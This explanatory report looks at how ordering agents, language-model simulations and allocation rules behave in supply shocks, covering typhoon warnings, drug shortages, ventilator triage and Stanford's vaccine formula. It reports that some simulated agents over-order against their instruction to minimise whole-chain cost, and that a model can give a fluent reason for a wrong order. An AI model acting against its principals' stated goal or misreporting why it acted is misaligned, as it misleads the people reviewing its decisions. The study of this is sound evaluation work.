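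Long and colleagues compare their agents with students and with each other, but not with a fixed rule. A rough calculation suggests that costs would be much lower if each company simply repeated the order it had just received. The calculation assumes the standard 12 cases in stock at each company and the delays in the study's sample prompt, which are one week for an order to reach the supplier and two for the beer to arrive. When demand doubles, each company's stock falls by four cases a week for three weeks, from 12 to zero, and stays there without a backlog. The whole game costs less than $200. If orders take two weeks to reach the supplier, backlogs remain and the cost is about $550, still far below the trained model's $952.

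The rule works well here by luck, because the starting stock happens to match the shock. A larger jump in demand would leave every company permanently short. But the rule gives the same result in every run, and achieving lower costs than students is not enough to justify replacing it with a language model. One possible advantage of a language model is that it can recognise a suitable rule for itself. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article on the project by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reports that the newer reasoning models often applied an order-up-to policy without being told to.

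### How much one doubling of demand can show

In each training game, weekly demand varied randomly around a fixed average of between 5 and 20 cases. The trained model had therefore not practised a change like the jump from four cases to eight, and its steady response is mildly encouraging.

The step in demand from 4 to 8 is still a mild shock. Demand doubles once and stays at a level well within the amounts the model saw in training. No factory closes, no outside event slows deliveries, and customers never stop buying because they have stocked up. An agent that overreacts to a backlog may do much worse when a closed supplier causes it, because ordering more then brings no more beer. The 4-to-8 step is also the best-known demand pattern in the field, so a language model may have read about it.

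Thirty runs are also too few to rule out rare disasters, since they have only a 26% chance of including one that happens in 1% of games. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may order more steadily. These limits don't undermine the finding that the same agent can produce very different results in the same conditions. No one has yet tested whether training would keep it stable in a pandemic.

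### Emergency orders under a spending limit

In the 25-week experiment, Long and colleagues set each agent's limit at twice the total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases over the game, so each agent can order up to 368 if a case costs one unit of budget. Real buyers could not set a limit this way because they don't know total demand in advance.

A buyer who expected demand to stay at four cases a week would forecast 100 cases and set the limit at 200. That just covers the 184 cases customers want. If demand had risen to 12 cases a week instead of eight, customers would have wanted 268, and the money would have run out around week 20. Long and colleagues warn that a tight limit may prevent a proper response to a genuine shock, but they did not test one.

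Genuine demand can exceed twice the normal level. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only half of prescriptions being filled for patients on ventilators* reports that demand for drugs needed by ventilator patients rose by 213% from January to April 2020. If the hospital glove store's demand rose as much, it would go from 10 boxes a day to about 31. A limit of twice normal demand could be set as 20 boxes a day or as a total of 2,000 boxes over 100 days. The daily limit would cover 64% of what the wards need each day, while the total would cover everything for 64 days and nothing for the remaining 36.

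Medicine supply already has limits of both kinds. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets yearly national production quotas for certain controlled drugs, and in April 2020 it raised them by 15% for some substances used in COVID-19 care (DEA, 2020). The increase applies to a whole year's production, so it can't be compared with the rise in hospital demand, but it shows that someone needs the authority to change a limit quickly. Further down the chain, many manufacturers and distributors set thresholds that can restrict a customer's purchases of controlled drugs and prompt a report to the DEA, according to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP).

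In the first weeks of the pandemic, an unusually large order could indicate either misuse or a full intensive care unit. DEA's *Distributor Questions and Answers on Common Scenarios During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020), since withdrawn, told distributors to keep looking for suspicious orders but to recognise that an increase might be legitimate. It told them to ask the customer for an explanation when in doubt, and to record it.

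An ordering agent's limit could work the same way. The glove store would send its order for the first 20 boxes immediately and pass the other 11 to a person, who would check how many gloves the wards are using. The check should not rely on the agent's explanation, since a model that has misread the situation can still produce a fluent reason for the wrong order. Further up the chain, the reviewer needs to know what the final customers are buying, because panic ordering by several other companies may already have inflated the incoming orders.

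Testing such a limit requires at least two scenarios. In one, demand stays constant but the agent orders far too much, as it did in the Beer Game. In the other, demand actually triples. The limit has to stop the large order in the first scenario and release it in the second before the shelves are empty. The simulation should also include the time the reviewer takes to answer.

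## How language-model agents respond to warnings and shortages

Unlike a formula, a language model can read a typhoon forecast or a regulator's notice. The Beer Game agents in the previous section received no such messages, but agents in two other simulations did. In one, a typhoon may close a port, and in the other, a regulator tells a drug market about shortages. Agents in both simulations ordered more after the news, but it is far from clear that the extra orders helped anyone.

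### A port that may close

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) adds a port to the Beer Game. An overseas factory ships through the port to an importer. The importer supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Each period is a day. Customers want between 0 and 8 units a day, 4 on average, and every company knows this. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive. A unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and a unit owed to a customer costs 1.0.

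The simulated port's closures are based on records of real storms. The researchers matched the tracks of 240 typhoons between 2019 and 2025 with satellite counts of ships calling at 136 ports in 30 countries. (They use "typhoon" for any tropical storm above a certain wind speed, wherever it forms.) Traffic fell sharply in 46% of cases where a storm passed within 400 km of a port, so the simulated port closes with a probability of 50%. Each closure lasts three days, which is deliberately severe, since the median disruption in the records meant a loss of 1.8 days of normal traffic and about one in ten meant a loss of more than 3.2.

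Delays continue after the port reopens. During the closure, 12 units pile up, and about 4 more arrive every day afterwards. In the records, clearing such a queue typically took four times as long as the closure. The simulated port therefore releases at most 5 units a day after it reopens, one more than usually arrives, and takes 12 days to clear the queue.

If the port closes, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19. On day 11, every company receives a warning that the chance of closure is 50%. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announces its decision. Because an order takes four days to arrive, only what the importer orders by day 12 can get through before the closure. When the update arrives, the importer can therefore no longer build up stock before the closure, although it can still stop placing extra orders.

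| | Port closes | Port stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then update to 70% | 35% | 15% |
| Warning, then update to 30% | 15% | 35% |
| No warning | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows together describe a world with warnings, and the last row describes a world without them. The stated chances are accurate. In half of all cases, the chance of the port closing is updated to 70%, and the port then closes in 35 ÷ 50 = 70% of those cases.

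For each language model, Joo and colleagues ran these six scenarios on the same ten sequences of customer demand. They ran ordinary formulas on 1,000 sequences, including those ten. When an agent faced a prompt it had already answered on the same sequence, the researchers reused its recorded answer. The scenarios are therefore identical until the day their messages first differ, despite chance variation in the model's replies.

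### What a warning is worth

Joo and colleagues define

value of the warning = expected cost without it − expected cost with it.

Without a warning, a chain that follows an order-up-to policy costs 594 over the 40-day run if the port stays open and 709 if it closes, or about 652 on average. If a warning lowers the average to about 645, it is worth roughly 7. A warning would never have a negative value for a perfect decision-maker, who could simply ignore it, so a negative value means that the response to the warning raised the average cost.

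To judge the size of a response, the researchers use a proportionate buffer, the amount of supply that the importer can expect to lose:

buffer = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand.

Under the first warning, the buffer is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. After the update, it rises to 8.4 or falls to 3.6. The importer adds the buffer to its usual target stock and removes it when the danger has passed.

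Over the 1,000 demand sequences, the full buffer lost 0.9, which is practically nothing. A buffer half that size gained 6.3, the best result of any size tested, while one four times the proportionate size lost 111.

One scenario shows why the full buffer is disappointing. If the update gives a 70% chance of closure and the port does close, the full buffer saves 41.9 in backlog costs at the importer, wholesaler and retailer. But it adds 16.0 in storage costs there and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which cannot fill the importer's extra orders immediately, so the net saving is 12.5. Half the buffer saves a net 16.5, because it reduces the added costs by more than it reduces the backlog savings. If the port stays open after the same update, the full buffer costs 18.0 more than no buffer.

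The best buffer was a quarter or half the size of the proportionate one in all eight variations the researchers tried, including one that doubled the cost of backlog. Even in that variation, a missing unit cost only four times as much per day as a unit in stock, so the results don't show that half the expected loss is enough for a hospital that weighs missing medicines much more heavily.

Which company holds the buffer also matters. When every company added the full amount, the warning was worth −63. In the scenario with a 70% update and a closure, the retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day), but the importer's rose from 108 to 147. The retailer and wholesaler had emptied the importer's shelves just before its deliveries stopped.

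### Four language models under the same warning

The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each chain, separate copies of one model ran the four companies, with instructions to minimise the companies' combined cost. The prompt did not mention the Beer Game, to make it harder for the models to recognise the exercise.

The first column of figures below compares each chain's extra orders on days 11 to 15 with those of a formula-run chain whose importer uses the full proportionate buffer. The formula-run chain orders 14 extra units when the update gives a figure of 70%.

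| Chain | Extra orders, relative to the proportionate buffer | Cost without warning or closure | Cost added by a closure without warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to, full buffer | 1 | 593 | 55 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 618 | 47 | −17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 686 | 37 | −26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 1,051 | 14 | −169.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 852 | 15 | −61.9 |

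The losses for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant, but those for Terra and Sol are not. The warning raised costs on all ten demand sequences for both the Opus and Sonnet chains, compared with seven for Sol and five for Terra. If the warning made no difference, the probability of a chain's ten results all going in the same direction would be 2 × (1 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

A second test compares the models with the best formula, which uses half the buffer. Sol, Opus and Sonnet did significantly worse than the formula, but Terra did not. However, ten sequences are too few to detect a small effect. The formula's own gain of 7.8 on these sequences is not distinguishable from zero either, although its gain over 1,000 sequences is. Terra's results are therefore compatible with a small benefit, a moderate loss or no effect.

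The models' orders did depend on what the messages said. On the day of the update, Opus ordered 7.9 more units across the chain after a 70% update than after a 30% one, compared with 3.9 for the proportionate-buffer formula. But much of the extra stock was already on its way by then. After a 30% update, the formula ordered 1.9 units less than it would have without any warning, whereas Sonnet still ordered 5.4 more.

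Much of the excess came from companies that the port does not supply directly. In the Opus chain, the retailer and wholesaler together ordered almost 16 extra units, while the proportionate buffer requires none from either. They did so although every prompt showed where the port was. A Sonnet retailer explained that a possible closure justified building "a small buffer". This works against the instruction to minimise the cost of the whole chain, although it may sound prudent for one shop.

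Correct warnings did not help either. In the scenarios where the port closed, the warning did not lower average costs for any of the four models. False alarms caused 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's, but less than half of Opus's and Sonnet's.

### Why the closure cost the overstocked chains less

When there was no warning, the closure added 55 to the cost of the order-up-to chain but only about 15 to the cost of the Opus and Sonnet chains. The increase was smaller for Opus and Sonnet because they always kept too much stock, not because they had prepared for the closure.

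The order-up-to chain keeps a reserve of about one day's demand at each of the three companies below the factory, so three days without deliveries soon leave it owing goods, which costs 1.0 per unit per day. In an overstocked chain, a missed delivery mostly reduces a surplus that was costing 0.5 per unit per day, but that surplus adds costs on every other day too. With a closure and no warning, the Sonnet chain cost about 1,065 in total and the order-up-to chain about 649. Ranking the chains only by the cost the shock added would put the two most expensive ones first.

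### Orders that arrived too late

Sonnet ordered fewer extra units than Opus during the warning but lost nearly three times as much. Order-up-to chains with buffers large enough to match Sonnet's extra orders lost only 23 to 37, so the number of extra units alone does not explain Sonnet's loss.

Timing explains more of it. In the scenario with a 70% update and a closure, Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when the importer's goods could still get through, while the other models placed 38% to 51% of theirs. Over days 16 to 19, the other three chains ordered less than they would have in the same closure without a warning, because they had already stocked up. The Sonnet chain ordered 30.8 units more than it would have without a warning. Nothing the importer ordered in those four days could arrive before the port reopened, and the queue slowed deliveries afterwards.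 The wholesaler kept drawing on the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled from 64 to 191 unit-days.

A statistical analysis of the daily orders suggests that the Sonnet agents, like the people in Sterman's Beer Game, gave too little weight to their supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. The Sonnet importer took account of 27% of its supply line and the wholesaler 13%, compared with 34% for the people and between 47% and 90% for Terra, Sol and Opus. The Sonnet retailer and factory tended to order more when more goods were on the way. Four models are too few to show that this caused the loss. Joo and colleagues suggest testing this directly by showing each agent the total of its stock and supply line, less its backlog, and seeing whether the losses shrink.

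The spending limits that steadied the Beer Game chains would probably not prevent this kind of loss. The 30.8 extra units, spread over four companies and four days, come to less than two per company per day, so a limit of twice normal demand would let most such orders through. A rule that subtracts goods already on order, as an order-up-to policy does, would address the problem more directly.

The experiment used one prompt wording and a low reasoning setting, so the same models might do better under other conditions. The port also carries only this chain's cargo, so the companies' own excess orders lengthen the queue after it reopens. At a port with many users, over-ordering by one chain would delay its own goods less and other users' goods more.

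### A simulated drug market

The companies in the typhoon study share one goal, but in a medicine shortage, manufacturers want profit, hospitals want supplies and a regulator wants to protect patients. Each also knows things the others do not. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play all three roles in a simulated market for one essential drug. The market has a regulator representing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a single buyer representing many hospitals, and two to ten manufacturers.

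Each period is a quarter of a year:

1. Some manufacturers may lose part of their capacity. Only they know how much they have lost and for how long.
2. The regulator learns which manufacturers have problems and how large the last shortage was. It decides whether to publish an announcement.
3. The unaffected manufacturers decide whether to pay for more capacity, which becomes available in the next quarter. At the same time, the buyer decides how much to order.
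4. The simulator divides the order equally among the manufacturers and passes whatever the affected ones cannot fill to the rest, up to their capacity.

A manufacturer whose orders suddenly rise cannot tell whether a competitor has failed or hospitals are stocking up. Expanding capacity is profitable in the first case but may not be in the second. It is also less profitable if every competitor expands, so manufacturers can respond to the same alert in opposite ways. In one run with nine manufacturers, one expanded its capacity by 30% in response to an urgent alert, while another did nothing because it expected its competitors to expand. Average supply was lower in markets with more manufacturers, which Cui and colleagues attribute to this caution.

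### How well the simulation matches real shortages

Cui and colleagues collected 476 archived copies of the FDA's shortage list from January 2023 to August 2024 and extracted 2,925 shortage reports. From these they reconstructed 51 shortages that had ended. In 11 of them, a manufacturer had stopped making the product, and in the other 40 the list gives no reason. The main check compares how long each shortage lasted:

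lag = (simulated length − real length) ÷ real length.

In the 11 cases with a known cause, the average lag was 4.5% when OpenAI's GPT-4o played every role in the simulation. When GPT-4o instead predicted the whole course of the shortage in one reply, the average was −28.3%. The averages for three other models were also closer to zero in the simulation than with a single prediction, although they ranged from −35.8% to 19.1%.

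The 4.5% is weaker evidence than it seems. Each simulation stops when the real shortage ended, and a shortage that has not cleared by then counts as only one quarter too long. The 11 shortages lasted six quarters on average, and for a shortage of that length the lag cannot exceed 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, however badly the simulated market performs. The prompts also give the regulator and the buyer the number of quarters in the run, which is the real length of the shortage. In the 40 cases without a stated cause, the average lag was −34.8%, further from zero than the single prediction's −23.1%.

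When Cui and colleagues removed the regulator's announcements from the 11 cases, the average lag rose from 4.5% to 19.1%. Given the ceiling, hardly any of the simulated shortages seem to have cleared before the run ended. Without the announcements, manufacturers were more reluctant to expand, and the buyer kept stockpiling after deliveries fell short. The announcements therefore helped in the simulation, but because the runs were cut off, it is impossible to know how much longer the shortages would have lasted without them.

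### What early alerts changed

In those runs, the regulator announced shortages only after confirming them. Cui and colleagues also tested a regulator that warns of possible shortages at early signs of trouble. With that regulator, the buyer's average stockpiling more than doubled, from 7.7% to 16.9%. Cui and colleagues describe total supply as "largely unchanged" but give no figure. Manufacturers held back because they were unsure whether the demand would last.

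Part of this result follows from the way the simulation works. The manufacturers begin with exactly enough capacity to meet patients' needs, so a larger order cannot produce more medicine until a manufacturer expands. The buyer's instructions also list FDA alerts as a legitimate reason to stockpile, so an agent that follows them will stockpile when alerts come earlier. Rerunning the test without that sentence would show how much of the increase comes from the model rather than the instruction. Cui and colleagues tested early alerts on the 40 cases without a stated cause, where the simulation matched history less well than a single prediction did.

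The simulator measures a shortage by comparing supply with orders instead of patients' needs, which makes stockpiling look even worse. Suppose patients need 100 units a quarter and four manufacturers can each make 25. One loses 56% of its capacity, the average in the 11 cases with a known cause, so it makes 11 units and total supply falls to 86. If the buyer orders 100 units, the recorded shortage is 14. If it orders 130, the manufacturers still deliver 86, but the recorded shortage rises to 44. Patients are no worse off that quarter, though a regulator who reacts to the larger number may alarm the market further.

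### Hoarding by people

People hoard even when it cannot help them. *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (Sterman and Dogan, 2015) extended the Beer Game experiment in which customer demand stayed constant and all players knew it. No buyers competed for the same goods and no supplier had a capacity limit, so there was never a good reason to stock up. *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* (Sterman) reports that 22% of participants still placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand.

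As in the original experiment, players who distrusted their partners ordered extra and so caused the shortages they feared. The typhoon agents reacted more mildly. The importer in the Opus chain added more than any other company below the factory, ordering about 16 extra units over five days in which customers wanted 20.

*To Trust or to Stockpile* (Mohaddesi, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer human comparison. Participants ran a drug wholesaler for 35 simulated weeks, and a program suggested each order using an order-up-to policy. In week 28, they learned that their manufacturer had shut down because of COVID-19. The shortage did not affect most of them until week 33, so they had time to prepare.

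Of the 121 players analysed, 46% were "hoarders", who often ordered more than the program suggested, even before the news. Another 40% were "reactors", who followed the suggestions until the shutdown and then stopped, and 14% followed them almost throughout. Heavy over-ordering may have been more common than these figures show, since the researchers excluded 14 players with extremely poor results, about half of whom had bought far too much.

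The label "hoarder" is a little unfair, because players had reasons to order more than suggested. The suggested orders made no allowance for the shutdown, and each missing unit cost $10 a week, while each unit in stock cost $1. One customer also moved its orders elsewhere when the wholesaler failed to deliver. A player who had over-ordered every week before the shutdown had no backlog during it, and some reactors regretted not buying more straight away.

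The players' behaviour after the shutdown is harder to justify. Some could see how much stock the manufacturer had, which Mohaddesi and colleagues expected to calm them. It seemed to in the quiet weeks at the start. During the recovery, however, the largest over-orders were more common among hoarders who could see that the manufacturer had restocked than among those who could not. The researchers suspect that memories of the real shortages of 2020 played a part.

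Nobody has yet given people the typhoon warnings, so it isn't known whether they would do better than the models. Language models also can't simply replace people in such tests. Croson and Donohue found that human players' orders varied less when they could see the other companies' stocks. When *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the experiment with language models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini clearly showed this benefit. Agents based on the Llama and Qwen models showed it in almost no position in the chain. This is another reason to be cautious about the simulated hospital buyer in ShortageSim.

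### When extra stock takes supply from others

Whether a reserve is prudent depends largely on when the buyer builds it. Suppose two hospitals each use 10 boxes of gloves a day and their supplier can make 24. If each orders 12 a day for ten days before a likely closure, each gains a reserve of 20 boxes. The extra boxes come from idle capacity, so nobody goes short.

Suppose the hospitals wait until the supplier's output has fallen to 12 boxes a day, which the supplier divides in proportion to orders. If both hospitals order 10, each receives 6. If one raises its order to 20, it receives 8 and the other receives 4. If both order 20, each receives 6 again. Ordering more can change each hospital's share, but the two still receive only 12 boxes in total.

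ShortageSim cannot represent this conflict because it has only one buyer. The typhoon study has no rival buyers either, but it shows a similar conflict within a single chain, where the wholesaler built its reserve from the importer's. A test for hospital purchasing would need at least two buyers and should record shortages at both, because an agent could otherwise score well by emptying a warehouse that also supplies another hospital.

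Over-ordering can be a calculated attempt to get a larger share or simply a reaction to scarcity. Sterman (2015) explains in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that the two call for different remedies. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, one driver in New Jersey joined a half-mile queue for petrol with a tank three-quarters full. If such drivers are acting strategically, a limit on purchases should shorten the queue, but if they are frightened, a limit may convince them that the shortage is real and lead more of them to join it.

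A tester can find out which explanation fits a language-model agent by running the same shortage twice and telling the agent each time how the supplier will divide its stock. In the first run, the supplier divides it in proportion to orders. In the second, it goes by past use, so a larger order brings no more goods. If the agent stops over-ordering in the second run, it was competing for a share, and changing the supplier's rule may be enough to restrain it. If it continues, the limit has to come from outside the agent.

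## Allocating hospital beds, ventilators and vaccines in a pandemic

If a hospital has 40 ventilators and 55 patients who need one, ventilators ordered today will probably arrive too late. Somebody has to decide which patients get the 40 it has. A controller that makes this decision is allocating a fixed supply, whereas a controller handling a glove shortage can order more.

Mistakes in allocation have different consequences from mistakes in ordering. An ordering system that buys too little on Monday can buy more on Tuesday, and many customers share the shortage. A wrong allocation harms one identifiable patient, who may die before the next decision. The fill rate is also much less useful as a measure. With 40 ventilators for 55 patients, it is 73% no matter who receives them, so a test has to record who went without and what happened to them.

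Ventilators are usually rationed by a written rule based on the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance in only 26 states, and this guidance differed significantly between states.

### A learned policy for ventilators

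Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained a neural network to allocate ventilators. Doctors decide who needs a ventilator, and the network selects which of those patients get one. Each day it receives the condition of the patient in every bed, based on 38 facts such as vital signs and chronic illnesses, and whether that patient is already on a ventilator. It also receives running totals of how many Black, white, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. It then outputs yes or no for each bed, with no more yeses than available ventilators. In the main version, the network does not take a ventilator from a patient who still needs it.

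The daily reward in training is

patients discharged alive − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × imbalance.

The imbalance compares each group's share of the patients who needed a ventilator, *p*, with its share of those who received one, *q*:

imbalance = sum over groups of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*).

(The printed equation adds this term, but the text describes it as a penalty, so it must count against the policy.) If two groups each make up half of the patients but receive 60% and 40% of the ventilators, the imbalance is 0.020. Multiplying this by 1,000 gives a penalty of 20 points a day, the same as for 20 deaths.

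With 100 beds, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of patients who could get ventilators, far too many to compare. The network instead estimates two values for each patient, one with a ventilator and one without, and the available ventilators go to the patients with the largest difference between the two. It takes all the patients as input together, so one patient's values can depend on who else is waiting.

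The data cover 11,773 intensive-care admissions in one American health system from March 2020 to January 2023. Every patient had received a ventilator. To simulate a shortage, the researchers limited the number of ventilators and assumed that anyone refused one died at once, while the others progressed as their medical records showed. Daily demand peaked at 85, so they trained 85 policies, one for each possible number of ventilators.

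The table shows the results for 40 ventilators, on 5,271 admissions not used in training. Survival is scaled so that 100% means as many survivors as with no shortage and 0% means none. The parity ratio is the lowest group's chance of getting a ventilator divided by the highest group's.

| Rule | Survival | Parity ratio | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
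| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| SOFA score | 80.9% | 92.4% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA score, chronic illness and age | 82.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Learned, no fairness term | 84.8% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Learned, with fairness term | 85.4% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The fairness term closed most of the racial gap without costing lives. A much larger weight on fairness did reduce survival.

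The learned policies seem to gain part of their advantage by choosing patients who need ventilators for less time. They gave ventilators to about 82% of patients, compared with 78% under the best standard rule, and treating more patients with the same 40 machines generally requires shorter use per patient. White patients in the data spent an average of 4.3 days on a ventilator, Black patients 5.9 and Hispanic patients 6.5. A policy that learns to prefer patients with shorter ventilator use will therefore tend to prefer white patients even if it ignores race. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would account for the wide gap in the version without the fairness term.

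The shortage was also less severe on average than at the peak. The 40 machines could meet only about half of peak demand, but average demand in the test period was around 55, so even a lottery could serve three-quarters of the patients.

The learned policy's advantage depends on how many of the patients it turns away die. In a version of the test where the hospital could reassign ventilators every day, the policy's survival rate was 2.1 percentage points above the best standard rule's if every refused patient died, but only 0.2 points above if one in ten died for lack of a ventilator. A policy trained on only the first three months of the pandemic still reached a survival rate of 83.7% in the main test, above every standard rule, which suggests that a hospital would not need years of data.

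### Beds that open late or stay blocked

Later simulations deal with beds, whose number can change during a surge. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) tests policies for requesting hospital beds in an 18-week simulation with a six-week epidemic in the middle. Five days after the epidemic begins, the hospital expands from 337 beds to 400 by opening temporary areas and cancelling planned operations. A harsher test would open the beds later or without enough nurses.

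*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses a learned model to generate the course of each patient's stay, and tests units with 12 to 32 beds. In one experiment, patients who are well enough to leave must wait for a transfer. New patients arrive every two and a half hours, or nearly ten a day, and each transfer takes four hours. With a single transfer slot, at most six patients a day can move out, so the unit could fill up no matter how well it chose whom to admit. A tester who looked only at the priority rule would wrongly blame it for crowding caused by slow transfers.

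### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which of its staff would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many of them were treating COVID-19 patients every day, while some senior doctors had worked from home since March.

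Stanford administrators at first blamed the vaccine algorithm. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) points out that it involved no machine learning. People had written a rule that combined age, job and public-health guidance, and the computer applied it. Experts interviewed for the article thought that the rule gave weight to age because older people are more likely to die of COVID-19, and that it ignored who was meeting infected patients. A 68-year-old clinician who saw patients by video would rank above a 30-year-old working on a COVID-19 ward.

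Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that a chief resident told colleagues they had also lost out partly because they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Residents move between departments, so the formula may have been unable to count exposure for the people whose exposure was most varied.

A simple test before launch would have been to run the formula on the staff list and count the chosen people by job. Even if 50,000 people had been competing for the doses, a random draw would have given residents about 130. The formula's total of seven would have stood out immediately, even to someone who didn't understand the formula. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested an even easier test, in which staff enter their own age, job and level of training and see where they rank.

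Stanford apologised and soon replaced the formula with one that gave more weight to exposure to COVID-19 at work (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020).

### Sepsis alerts in 2020

Nurses' attention is scarce too, and hospital software helps allocate it. The Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system used in many American hospitals, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

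| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients, but this explains only part of the change. If all the missing patients had been ones without alerts, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from the model's response to a new disease.

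Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Retail forecasts failed in a similar way that spring, but a shop's engineers could compare predictions with sales within days, whereas a hospital has to review medical records to find out whether a patient had sepsis.

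A tester could have anticipated some of this by taking old records, removing patients admitted for planned surgery, adding more patients with severe pneumonia, and counting the alerts per nurse. Hospitals still need to check the updated software locally. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays and found that its performance still varied considerably between institutions, with many false alarms.

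### Ten patients, six ventilators, then four

The Stanford formula would have failed at almost any number of doses, but other rules look fair until supplies fall. Suppose ten patients will die without a ventilator. Three of them are on dialysis for kidney disease, and with a ventilator their chances of survival are 70%, 65% and 20%. The other seven have chances of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 50%, 40% and 30%. One rule gives priority to the patients with the best chances, and another to those with the worst. A lottery serves as a comparison.

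| | Best chance first | Worst chance first | Lottery (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six ventilators** | | | |
| Expected survivors | 4.65 | 2.75 | 3.63 |
| Dialysis patients treated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.8 of 3 |
| Other patients treated | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4.2 of 7 |
| **Four ventilators** | | | |
| Expected survivors | 3.30 | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| Dialysis patients treated | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.2 of 3 |
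| Other patients treated | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2.8 of 7 |

With six ventilators, the best-chance rule treats dialysis patients slightly more often than other patients, so a tester who tried only that number would pass it. With four ventilators, it treats no dialysis patients and just as many of the others, because both of the lost machines would have gone to people on dialysis. Under the opposite rule, the same cut takes both machines from dialysis patients too, because two of them rank in the middle of the list whichever end the rule starts from.

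Repairing the rule in this case means reserving one of the four ventilators for a dialysis patient. This replaces a patient who has a 75% chance of survival with one who has a 70% chance, which lowers the expected number of survivors by only 0.05. But a hospital can make this repair only if it has tested the rule with four ventilators.

Running totals can hide the problem. Suppose ten such patients arrive every day, and the hospital has six ventilators free on each of the first four days and four on the fifth. Under the best-chance rule, by the end of the fifth day dialysis patients have received 8 ventilators for 15 requests (53%), and the others 20 for 35 (57%). The parity ratio rises from 86% to 93% on the fifth day, although no dialysis patient gets a ventilator that day. Li and colleagues' fairness term relies on such running totals, but they also plot each group's share at every level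 of capacity, which is the better check.

### Whether a simulator can score an allocation rule

It would be unethical to ration ventilators at random to find out which rule works best. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that rules should be compared by simulation before a crisis, ideally using records from a hospital that almost ran out of ventilators. Everyone in those records got a ventilator, so researchers know whether each patient a rule would have refused could have lived. The group has run eight strategies 10,000 times each on data from New York's spring 2020 surge but has not yet published the outcomes.

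Their earlier study shows how useful this can be. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied New York State's guideline to 674 patients over a simulated 15-day crisis, in which about 164 lost or never received a ventilator. Of those, 44.4% would have survived with one, whereas only 34.8% of the patients who received the reassigned ventilators survived. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), but a guideline meant to save the most lives should produce a clear difference in the other direction.

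Nearly all of the losses, about 154, came from taking ventilators away after a trial period. Most simulations cover only the first decision and would have missed these losses. Missing data also distorted the first decision, much as at Stanford, because the guideline's simulation counted missing parts of the SOFA score as normal. Almost a third of the patients it gave top priority had no data for at least three of the score's six parts, and only 20% of those patients survived.

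The researchers then revised the guideline's lowest priority group. More people went without under the new version, about 188, but only 25.3% of them would have survived. The simulated rule therefore led to the deaths of about 47 potential survivors instead of 73. The new version needs to be tested on other patients, because the researchers used the same surge to choose the changes and to evaluate them.

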